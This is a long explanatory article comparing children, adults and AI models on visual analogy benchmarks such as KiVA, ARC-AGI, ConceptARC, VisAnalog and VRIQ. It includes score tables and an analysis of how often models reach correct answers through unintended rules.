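For the final version of the paper, the team tested 42 children and 250 adults. The children were just over four years old on average and answered ten items each. Everyone first did a practice item, in which a dot appeared on a geometric shape, and learned whether they were right. The team excluded anyone who failed the practice item three times.

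### Where children and GPT-4V part company

The next table gives results from the first version of the paper for children and GPT-4V, the strongest model in that version. The "how" scores cover only items where the solver answered "what" correctly.

| Change | Children: what | Children: how | Children: new object | GPT-4V: what | GPT-4V: how | GPT-4V: new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.7% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 100% | 98.4% | 95.9% |
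| Size | 95.0% | 81.6% | 90.0% | 94.7% | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| Number | 90.5% | 78.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 63.5% | 25.1% |
| Reflection | 75.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 35.9% | 30.3% |
| Rotation | 80.5% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 99.6% | 65.1% | 28.9% |

Adults scored at least 92% at every step. The children's percentages correspond to about 40 answers for each kind of change, so chance alone could move them by up to 15 points.

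Multiplying the first two scores gives the share of items in which a solver fully described the change. Readers can compare this with the share in which the solver picked the right picture.

| Change | Children: described it | Children: picked it | GPT-4V: described it | GPT-4V: picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 88% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Size | 78% | 90% | 94% | 77% |
| Number | 71% | 79% | 47% | 25% |
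| Reflection | 68% | 80% | 28% | 30% |
| Rotation | 61% | 63% | 65% | 29% |

Children picked the right picture at least as often as they correctly described the change. Some of that is luck, since a guess is more likely to be right on one question than on two in a row. GPT-4V showed the opposite pattern for size, number and rotation. It described rotations about as well as the children did, but scored no better than chance at finding the same rotation in a new object. With reflections, it had already failed at the second question.

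Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, scored between 28% and 37% on the last step for every kind of change, even though MANTIS recognised 99.3% of the colour changes as changes of colour. Their answers to the first question are also less impressive than they look, because both models reported a change every time the team showed them objects that hadn't changed.

The final version of the paper added OpenAI's o1, which did better than the other three models but worse than the children on number and reflection. It made most of its mistakes on the kinds of change that children also got wrong and adults took longest to solve.

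### Misreading the pictures or misapplying the rule

Yiu and colleagues also told the models the correct rule for number, rotation and reflection items. The models still failed to pick the right picture, so failing to work out the rule was not the only reason they struggled with the last step.

But to match a rotation in the last step, the solver also has to see the angle correctly a second time, first in the example and then in at least one of the answers. A solver that saw the angle in just under half of the items and guessed on the rest would match GPT-4V's 65.1% on "how". If its errors were independent, that solver would see the angle in both places about 23% of the time and, guessing otherwise, would pick the right picture in about 48% of items. GPT-4V scored much lower, at 28.9%. Difficulty seeing angles therefore explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it, unless GPT-4V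 often chose "doesn't apply".

### A new starting value

A solver can answer KiVA's number items without working out the rule. If three bowls become two, the new problem also starts with three apples, so the solver can look for the picture with two apples instead of applying the rule "one fewer".

KiVA-adults, a harder set of 2,900 items, removes this shortcut by changing the starting value. For example, three bowls become two, and the solver has to work out what happens to four apples. The set also adds changes such as doubling the number of objects or rotating them by 45 degrees.

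| Correct on the last step | Colour | Size | Number | Reflection | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 98.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 84.2% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4V | 92.7% | 53.7% | 26.7% | 32.9% | 30.0% |

None of the ten children who tried KiVA-adults did better than chance. Each child had ten items and would have needed about seven right answers to clearly beat chance, so the test could have missed a weak ability. Still, children did much better on KiVA. Three- to five-year-olds can match a change across objects when the start and end values stay the same, but they seem to have much more trouble when the same relation holds between different values, which is closer to what a Raven-style matrix requires.

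### Prompts and image layout

A model might be able to solve a problem but fail because of how the experimenters present the pictures. The team tested GPT-4V with the example and the three answers combined in one image and with them as separate images. Separate images raised its last-step score from 73.5% to 95.9% for colour and from 55.3% to 77.3% for size, so the combined image had considerably understated its ability on both. For the other three kinds of change, separate images lowered the scores by 4 to 8 points, and the scores were close to chance in both layouts.

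Prompting the models differently did not improve their performance. The team asked them to write code for each change, to reconsider their answers twice, or to write out instructions before answering. The team also showed the models two solved examples, while the children had one practice item.

The first two questions could act as a prompt for the last step. When the team left them out, a new group of 20 children did worse on that step, so part of the children's success came from an adult drawing their attention to what had changed. Adults were about as accurate without the questions, but slower. For o1, the questions made no difference with number, helped with rotation and hurt with reflection.

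### Later models on the last step

*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 700 KiVA items, with three attempts at each question. In a second run, a separate step compared the example with a list of known kinds of change and gave each model the one that fitted as a hint.

| Model | What | How | New object | All three right | New object, with hint |
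|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 35.1% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 81.0% | 39.3% | 30.7% | 57.0% |

The last step was still the weakest for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on describing how the object had changed. Gemini's 87.0% is above the children's average of about 81% across the five kinds of change, though well below the adults' 97%. Gemini and Claude described the changes equally well but scored almost 48 points apart on the new object, so the last step tests something that the first two don't.

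The hint raised Claude's score on the new object by nearly 18 points but its score on "how" by only one. Claude may have recognised the rule but not used it until it appeared in the hint. Runs with the hint also used 30% to 58% more text, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation.

Das and colleagues caution that the models may have trained on KiVA, which is public. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so a low score here is weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

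Another way to test the last step is to have a model draw the answer. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 the example and the new object and asked it to produce the missing picture. It managed changes of colour and size but scored below chance on reflection and rotation. Random errors wouldn't produce a score below chance, so Veo 3 was probably repeating the same kind of mistake, such as leaving the object's orientation unchanged.

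### A small network trained for the test

KiVA was a guest track at a computer vision workshop in October 2025, as Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) report in *Perception Test 2025*. The competition had three levels. At the easy level only the object was new, at the moderate level one visual feature also differed, and at the hard level two did.

jsalvasoler (2025), in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge*, describes the entry that came second. A network *f* looks at the "before" and "after" pictures together and turns the change between them into a vector. If *A* becomes *B* in the example, and the new object *C* becomes *D*₁, *D*₂ or *D*₃ in the answers, the network picks the answer *i* with the highest

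similarity(*f*(*A*, *B*), *f*(*C*, *D*ᵢ)).

Describing each picture separately and subtracting one vector from the other worked less well. The network has only 22.7 million parameters, yet it scored 100% on the easy and moderate levels and 95% on the hard one. Most of its errors involved counting.

This success is more like the high scores on RAVEN than the children's success. The network trained on about 1.3 million examples, nearly all generated by KiVA's own code, and these included settings missing from the official training set. It had to recognise familiar changes in new pictures, but the competition did not hold out any combination of change and object type from training.

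### Finding the rule in photographs

KiVA's second question may make the rule look easier to find than it is, because the solver only has to recognise it in a short list. Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026) removed the list of rules in *VisAnalog*. They edited a photograph in one to four steps, such as rotating it, flipping it, shifting its colours or swapping two of its quarters. A model is given the original and edited photographs, then answers a multiple-choice question about how a second photograph would look after the same edits.

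OpenAI's o3 scored 77.4% on questions with one edit and 30.7% on questions with four, where guessing would score 25%. People scored 100% and 90%, but each figure comes from ten questions, answered by two people who knew the list of possible edits and resolved their disagreements together.

To separate finding the rule from applying it, the team also told two open models exactly which edits to apply. In another condition, the team showed them the edited second photograph.

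| Model | Number of edits | Has to find the edits | Told the edits | Shown the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 51.3% | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 2 | 32.1% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 4 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 | 58.4% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 | 34.0% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4 | 30.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |

On VisAnalog problems with two edits, telling the models the rule raised their scores by 34 to 38 points, and showing them the result added less than 9 more. Finding the rule was therefore the main obstacle. This seems to contradict KiVA, where models still did poorly when given the rule, but the two tests require different things. A KiVA solver must tell three similar pictures apart, while a VisAnalog solver answers in words and can work through a list of edits one by one. With four edits, InternVL3.5 had as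 much trouble applying the edits as finding them.

### What children bring to the test

Children, like adults solving matrices, already know the rules from everyday life. A four-year-old, for example, has turned toys upside down many times. Children's scores therefore show that they can recognise a familiar change in another object after one practice item, but do not show whether they could extend a rule to a new visual feature.

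This experience might give children an unfair advantage over models, which learn mostly from still images and text. Yiu and colleagues chose everyday objects partly to be fair to models, whose training data is closer to photographs of such objects than to abstract shapes. They suspect that models do badly on number, rotation and reflection because they learn too little about the physical world from flat images. The competition result suggests that physically handling objects is unnecessary, at least for KiVA, since a small network learned all five kinds of change when it was trained on pairs of flat pictures.

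Children also did well on a test with no everyday objects. In *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues used child-friendly puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. Children and adults beat most of the language models. The youngest children made errors similar to the models', because both tended to fall back on a similar strategy when they couldn't find the rule.

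## ARC and ConceptARC: the same puzzles as text and as images

The coloured grids that Opiełka and colleagues gave to children follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples. For years people did far better than machines on these puzzles, but the gap has largely closed. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 98.5% of the puzzles in ARC's first version and 95.8% in the harder second version. But models normally receive the grids as numbers. On ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format, OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 77.1% with numbers, slightly more than people, but only 5.6% with images.

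### An ARC puzzle in colours and in digits

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids. The same rule turns every "before" into its "after", and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that Chollet built the rules from ideas he considers close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and basic spatial relations.

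The solver has to produce the whole answer grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect, so guessing scores close to zero. Solvers also can't infer the solution from the answer choices, as they could in RAVEN, because there are none.

For a language model, the experimenter replaces each colour with a digit: 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow, 5 for grey and so on. A very simple pair might look like this:

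```
Before      After
1 1 1       0 0 0
0 0 0       0 0 0
3 3 3       3 3 3
0 0 0       0 0 0
2 2 2       0 0 0
```

A person looking at the coloured version sees three bars on a black background, then sees the top and bottom bars disappear. The model has to work out from the digits that three neighbouring 3s form a bar, but it receives the colour and place of every cell without error. The digits also give the colours an order that the picture lacks, with green (3) above red (2), although this order is irrelevant to the puzzle.

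Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't prepare a procedure for every rule in advance, as it can for the four rules in RAVEN. But the rules draw on a common stock of ideas, and 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles are public, so developers can train systems on them. A new ARC puzzle therefore mostly tests whether a solver can find a new combination of familiar ideas, rather than whether it can apply a rule to an attribute that the rule never governed in training.

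### Scores on the first two versions

The original test is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and an annual contest, introduced ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The table shows how scores on both have changed over time.

| Date | Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 20% | – |
| Early 2024 | Best system | About 34% | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | About 54% | – |
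| December 2024 | o3-preview, high effort | 88% | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | – | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The figures for 2020 and early 2024, and o3's 3%, come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). Those for 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The figures are not all from the same puzzles. Contest entries run on a private set, while ARC Prize tests companies' models on a "semi-private" set, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers. o3-preview, an early version of o3, scored 88% on 100 semi-private puzzles, and 76% when set to reason less.

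The usual human figure for ARC-AGI-1, 64%, comes from yet another set of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* traces it to a study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For 99% of the evaluation puzzles, at least one of the ten people assigned to the puzzle solved it. Two other people, about whom nothing more is known, scored 97% and 98% on the private set. Late-2026 models have therefore clearly passed the average online participant and roughly matched those two.

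The human standard for ARC-AGI-2 is the combined result of a group, not an average score. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The group's combined score is therefore 100%, even if each member failed many of the puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% is slightly lower, but a typical person would not necessarily score higher than the model.

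Smaller models also made progress. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware. ARC Prize reported a winning score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25% and three other teams scored above 85%. The entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) used an openly available language model and reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of the model write and test small programs that turn "before" grids into "after" grids, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard, about twelve times o3's score from the year before.

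### ARC-AGI-3 and its two setups

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small games. The solver gets no instructions and has to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning by taking actions. The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

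Scores depend heavily on what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, called Provider Adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
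|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard score for Claude Fable 5.2 is 97.7%, which Faisal reports from ARC Prize's December results. ARC Prize does not name the setup for this score, but it is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, because the same list gives the Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

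Scores can differ more between setups than between models. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model.

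ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies because it is the same for all of them. The Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people, since a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, the model needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games are small and closed, with fixed mechanics and goals.

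This progress doesn't show whether models can solve the puzzles from images. Even in ARC-AGI-3, according to Zeng and colleagues, the model receives a 64×64 grid of numbers representing colours at each step.

### ConceptARC with numbers and with images

ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, has simpler puzzles than ARC. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "horizontal and vertical", "same and different", counting, and cleaning up stray cells. Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each. Researchers count each test grid as a task, for a total of 480.

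Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave all 480 tasks to three general-purpose models: o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented each task as digits and as images, with and without letting the model run Python. Each time, the model had one attempt and had to give both an answer grid and its rule in words. For comparison, the team used unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers with an editing tool and wrote down their rules.

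| Solver | Numbers | Numbers, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

A single run on 480 tasks can easily be off by four points in either direction, so o3 given the puzzles as numbers did about as well as people given them as images. Claude's 60.2% understates its ability, because it often wrote its answers in the wrong format. When the team accepted other formats, its score rose to 72.5%, but the image scores didn't change.

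The models often misread the images, getting the size of the grid wrong, putting an object slightly out of place or giving a colour the wrong number. When the models could use Python, Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers to image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. More reasoning didn't help o3 with images unless it could also use Python, which let it measure the picture with image-processing software.

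Small reading errors compound here, as they did for PrAE on 3×3 grids. A model that applies the right rule and reads 99% of cells correctly would get an entire 10×10 grid right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), if its errors were independent.

The results for individual concepts are consistent with this. In counting tasks, where the answer is often a single short row or column, o3 with Python scored 53% from images, against 61% for people. In clean-up tasks, where the solver has to remove stray cells and copy everything else, o3 scored 23% and people 89%. Vision can't fully explain o3's low score, since it scored only 47% on clean-up tasks given as numbers. It may have had trouble writing out large grids, and it often missed the intended rule.

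### Three kinds of rule

To find out how the solvers reached their answers, Beger and colleagues sorted the written rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses a different pattern. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, several objects lie one above another, and the top and bottom ones disappear. Given the grids as numbers, the three models produced one rule of each kind:

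- Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the topmost and bottommost coloured regions should go. This is the intended rule, and a person had written much the same.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, put shapes of equal size in the order of their colour numbers, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.
- o3 removed all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every example.

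A simplified version, in which all the bars have the same size, shows how Gemini's rule can fit the examples by accident.

| Grid | Bars from top to bottom | Left after removing top and bottom | Left after removing the two lowest numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | Blue (1), yellow (4), red (2) | Yellow | Yellow |
| Second example | Green (3), grey (5), red (2) | Grey | Grey |
| New grid | Grey (5), blue (1), yellow (4) | Blue | Grey |

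An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to be correct.

Some unintended rules did not involve colour numbers. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. In other puzzles, o3 made a separate rule for each example. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

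Sorting rules in this way requires judgement. Four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, and each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. For the full comparison, a second person reviewed each classification and the team discussed doubtful cases.

### How often right answers came from unintended rules

The next table covers only correct answers. The models worked from numbers, with medium effort and Python, and people worked from images.

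| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini rested on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were unclear or missing. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since online participants have little reason to write carefully once they have solved a puzzle. Of the human rules that the team could classify, 91.1% were intended.

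People and o3 differed almost entirely in how often their rules were unintended. Among classifiable rules behind correct answers, 3.9% of people's and 20.9% of o3's were unintended, while 5.0% of people's and 6.3% of o3's were incorrect.

The team later ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, using numbers but no Python. The share of rules in each category hardly changed from run to run. Unintended rules made up 32% of o3's rules, 36% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's, counting right and wrong answers together. But each model's rule stayed in the same category in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the tasks. A model might therefore use colour numbers on a puzzle in one run and recognise the top and bottom objects in the next. The examples above show what these models sometimes do, and a model that writes an unintended rule once may still be able to find the intended one.

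A model might also have found its answer some other way and made up the written rule afterward. The team checked whether the rules matched the answer grids, including the wrong ones, and they did in more than 90% of cases for every model. The rules are therefore useful evidence, though a rule can correctly describe a grid that the model produced some other way.

### Rules found and answers missed

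The published shares also show how often o3 found the intended rule in all 480 tasks, whether or not its answer was right. With numbers and Python, for example, o3 answered 75.6% of the tasks correctly and had the intended rule in 72.7% of those. It also had the intended rule in 9.4% of the tasks it got wrong. Together this makes

0.756 × 0.727 + 0.244 × 0.094 = 57.3%.

The same calculation for the other conditions gives the following results for o3 at medium effort.

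| How o3 received the puzzle | Correct answer | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 77.1% | 54.6% |
| Numbers, with Python | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Images | 5.6% | 30.4% |
| Images, with Python | 29.2% | 40.0% |

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy overstates models' ability to find humanlike rules when they receive numbers and understates it when they receive images. Without Python, switching from numbers to images lowered o3's accuracy by more than 70 points, but lowered its rate of finding the intended rule by only 24 points. With Python, Claude solved 6.9% of image tasks but found the intended rule in 14.4%, and Gemini solved 5.8% but found the intended rule in 23.5%.

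When o3 found the intended rule, it produced the correct grid 96% of the time from numbers but only 51% of the time from images, even with Python. Much of its low image score therefore came from errors in reading and reproducing grids after it had understood the rule. But the rule was also harder to find from images, where o3 missed it in 60% of tasks with Python and 70% without. Even if o3 had drawn its answers perfectly, it would still have done worse with images than with numbers.

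For people, the corresponding rate is at least 54%, counting only correct answers with a clearly intended rule. It would be about 67% if the unclear and missing rules were the intended ones as often as the other rules were. The team didn't collect rules from people who answered wrongly, some of whom may have understood the puzzle but made a mistake while drawing. So people probably found the intended rule more often than o3 did when given the puzzles as numbers, although o3 gave slightly more correct answers.

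### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

A puzzle with two or three examples always allows more than one rule, and a solver that finds a different rule from the designers' has not broken any instruction. Beger and colleagues accept this and don't call unintended rules incorrect. In a puzzle about inside and outside, for example, Gemini treated a black region as outside if it connected to the edge of the grid, which is a reasonable definition and arguably a more exact one than most people could give. A rule based on colour numbers is easier to fault, because it would change if someone numbered the colours in another order.

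The test grids offer a way to judge the rules without deciding what counts as humanlike. If an unintended rule is as good as the intended one, it should work equally well on a new grid. Combining the shares for right and wrong answers gives these success rates for tasks presented as numbers, with Python:

| Model | Correct answer with an intended rule | Correct answer with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
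| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

Unintended rules fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid about half the time or more. Some of the difference from intended rules may arise because models fall back on unintended rules in harder puzzles, where they also make more errors in applying a rule. Such errors can't explain much of the difference for o3, because its answer grid matched its stated rule 98% of the time. The unintended rules themselves usually gave the wrong result. This supports the view that they transfer less well, whether or not one prefers human ways of thinking.

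A second objection is that people and models did different tasks. People saw colours, which have no natural order, so they could not have used colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Colour numbers can't be the only cause of these shortcuts, though. When o3 received images and could use Python, unintended rules still accounted for 19% of its correct answers, almost the same share as with numbers. However, Python may have let it turn some of the images back into numbers.

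### Newer models and new symbols

All three models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. The newer models may also rely less on unintended rules. When o3 was given the grids as numbers and could use Python, it used such rules in 28.5% of the ConceptARC tasks and got the new grid wrong in 45% of those, or about 13% of all tasks. ARC Prize counts a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts is right, which would lower that share to about 6% if the attempts were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several other models miss only 1.5% of ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles are harder than ConceptARC's. They must either use unintended rules less often than o3 did or find ones that work more often on new grids.

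A small experiment on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a later model than the other three, suggests that at least some of the dependence on digits persisted after o3. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public ARC puzzles with a symbol, so 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. They left the puzzles otherwise unchanged and ran each version twice.

| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
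|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The change would make no difference to a person looking at coloured squares, but it lowered the model's score by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. The team's explanation is that GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles written as digits and overfitted to that format. The model may also have memorised some of the puzzles, since both sets are public, and symbols would make them harder to recognise. Or language models may keep track of digits in a grid more easily than punctuation marks, which would be a weakness in reading the input rather than in finding rules. Testing on newly made puzzles would rule out memory as an explanation, and swapping the digits among themselves, so that blue became 7 and red became 3, would change the encoding without introducing unfamiliar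 symbols.

GPT-5.2 is well behind the models that now lead ARC-AGI-2, so its drop may be larger than theirs would be. Their performance on ConceptARC's images is harder to predict, because ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as numbers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored high on Bongard-style problems made from aerial photographs, which shows that leading models can now find many rules from pictures alone. But those problems needed only a one-sentence answer, whereas ConceptARC requires the model to read the position and colour of every cell.

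## Picture puzzles given to general-purpose models in 2026

On ConceptARC, o3 often found the rule in a picture but got the puzzle wrong because it misread or miscopied cells. In 2026, researchers used new sets of picture puzzles to look for the same gap between finding the rule and answering correctly. In the largest study, whose current version dates from October, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85.1% of abstract matrices and people solved 88.3%, a difference too small to show that either did better. Models did worse on other abstract puzzles. The best model average over five kinds of puzzle was 70.9%, compared with 90.3% for people. When strong models had to describe the picture before answering, they still got 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong after describing it correctly.

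### Five kinds of puzzle in shapes and photographs

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 puzzles like those in aptitude tests, each with four possible answers. The five categories are completing a matrix, continuing a sequence, finding the odd one out, recognising a rotated figure and visualising objects in three dimensions. Each category has an abstract version made of geometric shapes (788 puzzles in all) and a natural version made of real objects and scenes (603 puzzles). One natural sequence shows frog eggs, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the answer is an adult frog.

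The abstract and natural versions match only by category. No abstract puzzle has a natural counterpart with the same rule, so comparing a model's two scores can't establish whether it applies a rule from shapes to photographs. The frog sequence couldn't have an abstract counterpart, because solving it depends on knowing how frogs grow.

Twenty volunteers each solved 30 puzzles from a sample of 300, with no time limit and no practice. Average human scores depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (Sule, Ince and colleagues, 2026) lists human averages for three other sets: 91% on PuzzleVQA, 75% on VisualPuzzles and 51% on MM-IQ.

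| Solver | Abstract, all categories | Natural, all categories | Abstract matrices | Natural matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 other models | 26.8% | 41.3% | 28.9% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.3% | 78.2% | 60.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% | 46.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 67.3% | 66.1% | 85.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 70.9% | 67.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
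| People | 90.3% | 97.7% | 88.3% | 96.7% |

The 17 other models include small open ones as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On abstract puzzles, they scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Most models, like people, did better on the natural puzzles, so those were probably easier overall. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, mainly because of rotation. It solved 84.8% of the rotation puzzles with shapes but only 35.1% of those with real objects, while Gemini solved 55.1% and 80.4%, respectively.

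The three leading models also had very different strengths on the abstract puzzles.

| Abstract puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 60.3% | 46.1% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Rotation | 55.1% | 76.8% | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| Sequences | 25.6% | 27.8% | 79.7% | 93.3% |
| Odd one out | 30.2% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| 3D | 35.2% | 23.8% | 44.8% | 85.0% |

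Some of these differences may come from the test conditions. The researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol write up to 16,384 tokens per puzzle but capped the other companies' models at 1,024. If private reasoning counted towards the cap, Gemini and Claude may have run out of tokens on long problems, which could explain why both scored near chance on abstract sequences. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off. The researchers also shrank every image to at most 250,000 pixels, about 500 by 500 for the whole puzzle, which makes small details harder to see.

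Three-dimensional puzzles were the weakest category for the leading models as a group. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, April 2026) had reported a similar weakness on a set of eight tasks that includes paper folding and mental rotation. People averaged 80% across the tasks, and none of the 18 models reached 50%. The strongest of those models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

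### Close to people on abstract matrices

As of October 2026, the study found no clear difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the human volunteers on abstract matrices. The volunteers scored 88.3%, but that score rests on 60 answers, so chance alone could move it by about eight points. The model scored 85.1% in one run on 141 matrices, which could be off by about six points. More reasoning didn't help, as the model scored five points lower at high effort, though that drop is also within the range of chance.

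On natural matrices, Gemini came closest to people, with 89.7% against 96.7%. It came closer still on natural odd-one-out puzzles, with 96.0% against 98.3%.

The matrices include no held-out pairings of a rule with an attribute. Some of the abstract puzzles were also adapted from public aptitude and civil-service tests. The team changed their shapes, counts, orientation or styling but kept the rules, so the originals could have been in a model's training data. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score therefore shows only that it can handle new pictures, the weakest of the four kinds of novelty.

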